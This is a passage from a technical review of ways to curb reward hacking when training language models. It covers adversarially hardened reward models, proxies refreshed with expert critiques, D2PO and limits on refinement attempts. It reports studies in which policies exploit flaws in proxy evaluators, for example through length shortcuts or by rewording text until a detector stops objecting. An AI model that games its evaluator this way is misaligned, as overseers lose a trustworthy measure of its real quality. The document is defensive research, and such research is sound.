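This took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The search also can't find a fault that both reward models share.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits with Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from the reference model, and an LLM judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training was not significantly better than a medium amount. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train an auditor to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. They report that an auditor trained in one domain also helped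 suppress exploits in others.

### Updating the evaluator on new outputs

Updating an evaluator during training, on responses the policy has written, avoids having to guess those responses in advance in order to harden it. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers then used these labels to train a new, much smaller reward model for the next run of reinforcement learning.

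Quality at high divergence held up far better than in the first round even when the new reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs, so fresh data helped without any increase in quantity. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, but training the reward model then takes longer each round. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

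Ye and Benton's experiments test updating most directly, because they measure how much of the possible improvement it recovers. They define the performance gap recovered as

(expert's score after training − starting score) / (highest attainable score − starting score)

The highest attainable score comes from training directly on about 100,000 of the expert's grades. Even then, the policy eventually collapsed into repetitive output, so the researchers chose the cut-off by hand. The gap was 39 points for Qwen3-8B's short stories and 18 points for Claude Haiku 4.5's research plans. In both cases, the proxy and the policy started as the same model.

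| Proxy | Qwen3-8B: gap recovered | Expert samples | Haiku 4.5: gap recovered | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, with early stopping | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Updated through its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, small budget | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, large budget | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

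The sample counts are relative to training directly on the expert's grades. The main prompt-based method used rubrics:

1. The current policy writes new responses, and the expert grades them with written comments.
2. The expert model turns ten graded responses into a rubric, and repeats this 10 to 20 times.
3. The researchers keep the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's on other responses, and average them.
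4. The policy trains for 50 steps against the proxy with these rubrics, and the expert grades 100 new responses.
5. If the expert's grades have not clearly fallen, step 4 repeats. Otherwise the process returns to step 1.

Each rubric needed only ten examples, so most of the expert's work went into comparing rubrics and watching for decline. For Haiku 4.5, rubrics did no better than the unmodified proxy. Quality barely rose after the first update in either setting, so the improvement for Qwen3-8B came mainly from having a good rubric early on. In EvoLM, too, training the rubric writer alongside the policy added only a point over training it beforehand.

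Putting whole graded examples in one shared prompt did little. Giving each story topic its own graded examples recovered about 35 per cent for Qwen3-8B with around 5,000 expert samples, but brought no gain for Haiku 4.5. It made no difference whether the expert graded random responses or ones the proxy seemed uncertain about.

The researchers fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, updating it at fixed intervals rather than waiting for quality to fall. The smallest Qwen3-8B run started with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 every 500 steps, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. Each run needed thousands of critiques at the start because small amounts of fine-tuning initially made the proxy agree less with the expert. The smaller Qwen3-8B runs eventually became unstable, though different training settings might have prevented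 this.

### Critiques and bare scores

Although a Qwen3-8B proxy trained only on the expert's scores had as much data as the largest run with critiques, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but this agreement fell quickly as the stories changed.

The likely explanation is that scores don't show why one story is better than another. If the better stories in a sample are also longer, a proxy can predict the scores from length, and the policy will soon exploit this. A critique that praises a story's structure and objects to its clichés rules out many such shortcuts. Proxies trained on the critiques without the scores also recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, so the critiques seem to contain most of the information the proxy needs.

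However, the score-only proxy differed from the others in two ways. It learned only from scores, and it produced a number directly instead of writing out an assessment first. Training a proxy that writes out an assessment but learns only from scores would show which difference matters, but Ye and Benton did not do this.

### Why over-optimised policies are hard to bring back

After several hundred training steps against a faulty proxy, giving the proxy new rubrics and examples usually didn't restore its initial agreement with the expert. The updated proxy also tended to give nearly all stories high scores, which left GRPO with little training signal.

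Wolf and colleagues point to a loss of variety in the policy. When they continued training the latest policy in each round, it over-optimised again in the second round and its average quality never recovered. Its entropy had fallen, so even a good evaluator had little variety to choose from. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model worked best. Blending the weights of the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't fix the worst runs.

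Ye and Benton also restarted training from the original model, using proxies saved from different rounds of fine-tuning. The proxy from the first round could not recover the full gap, but those from the second and third could. These later proxies stayed accurate for longer because they had learned from the outputs of later policies. Restarting repeats the policy's training but needs no new critiques.

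It would be better to notice the problem earlier. To a first approximation, a training step changes the expert's score in proportion to the average of

(expert's advantage) × (proxy's advantage)

over the policy's responses. A positive average should mean that training still helps. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell while the average was positive, possibly because incoherent or overlong responses cause sudden collapses that small-step approximations miss. Measuring agreement reliably also took about 1,000 expert samples. It can help a developer choose between proxies, but it can't replace checks on the policy's quality.

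### What the expert model leaves untested

In these experiments, the same Claude model wrote the critiques and measured the result. If the policy learned to exploit that model's mistakes, part of the recovered gap would come from that exploitation. Full recovery therefore means that the proxy reproduced the expert's judgement well, but is only indirect evidence that the stories and plans improved.

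Human experts would also work differently from the model, since they disagree with one another, get tired and may write shorter comments. Writing the 3,000 critiques that start the smallest run would take them 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The results cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

### Spending a small budget of preferences

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is a less demanding form of updating that needs only a choice between two responses. It trains a discriminator, usually a reward model, to label pairs of responses that the policy writes, and DPO trains the policy on those labels. At intervals, a trusted source labels a small selection of recent pairs, which are used to update both the discriminator and the policy. On a task that rewarded the number of different nouns in a short text, training used 1,000 trusted labels and 16,000 from the discriminator.

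The discriminator needed updates to stay accurate. Even a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 pairs fell at some points to about 50 per cent accuracy on the policy's current responses, no better than guessing. The updated discriminator stayed above chance, and its accuracy sometimes rose.

On three of four artificial tasks, D2PO reached a higher reward than online DPO with the same number of trusted labels, or reached a similar reward sooner. It showed no clear benefit in arithmetic. Singhal and colleagues report one case in which 100 labels were as effective as 300, but the reward they quote, 35, exceeds that task's stated maximum of 30. In a chat experiment with 500 GPT-4 labels, which cost $60, D2PO raised the scores given by GPT-4 more than the alternatives did. AlpacaEval results showed no consistent pattern, so the advantage may not extend beyond the evaluator that supplied the labels.

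Choices alone were enough in D2PO, whereas Ye and Benton's score-only proxy failed quickly. The tasks may explain the difference. Most of D2PO's tasks involved short texts and rewards that a simple program could compute, such as a count of nouns, and a discriminator can learn such a rule from few examples. The quality of a 1,000-word story is much harder to infer from a verdict alone.

### Remedies for refinement

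A KL penalty and mixed training tasks have no use in refinement, and the nearest equivalent to early stopping is a limit on the number of attempts. For a choice among K candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that the average loss of quality, compared with choosing the best candidate, is at most

2 · √( 2 · v · log K )

where v bounds the variance of the evaluators' average error. This limit rises by 41 per cent when K goes from 10 to 100, and halving v cancels the increase. The formula assumes certain well-behaved errors. If each candidate depends on earlier feedback, the errors must also remain unbiased and no more variable given everything that has come before. Refinement may break this condition, since a model that sees the marks can reword a sentence until the detector stops objecting to it.

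Ensembles can also be applied directly to step-by-step refinement. In the earlier example, a detector that missed a remaining error 30 per cent of the time left 55 per cent of the returned texts wrong. If a second detector with independent misses must also approve the text, both miss the error only 9 per cent of the time. The share of returned texts that are wrong then falls to about 26 per cent, while the average number of rounds rises from 2.3 to 3.7. If both detectors miss the same errors, the share stays at 55 per cent. Real detectors also raise false alarms, so adding another increases the risk that a model rewrites correct text.

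A developer can control length by rejecting revisions that grow without good reason, and can use programs to check for faults that have an exact test, such as the wrong language or missing numbers. Adversarial training and updates on the model's own revisions should improve an error detector, just as they improve a reward model. The updates may also stay useful for longer, because the model that writes the revisions isn't changing. A bad revision is easier to undo than a bad training run, if someone notices it, because the earlier text still exists.
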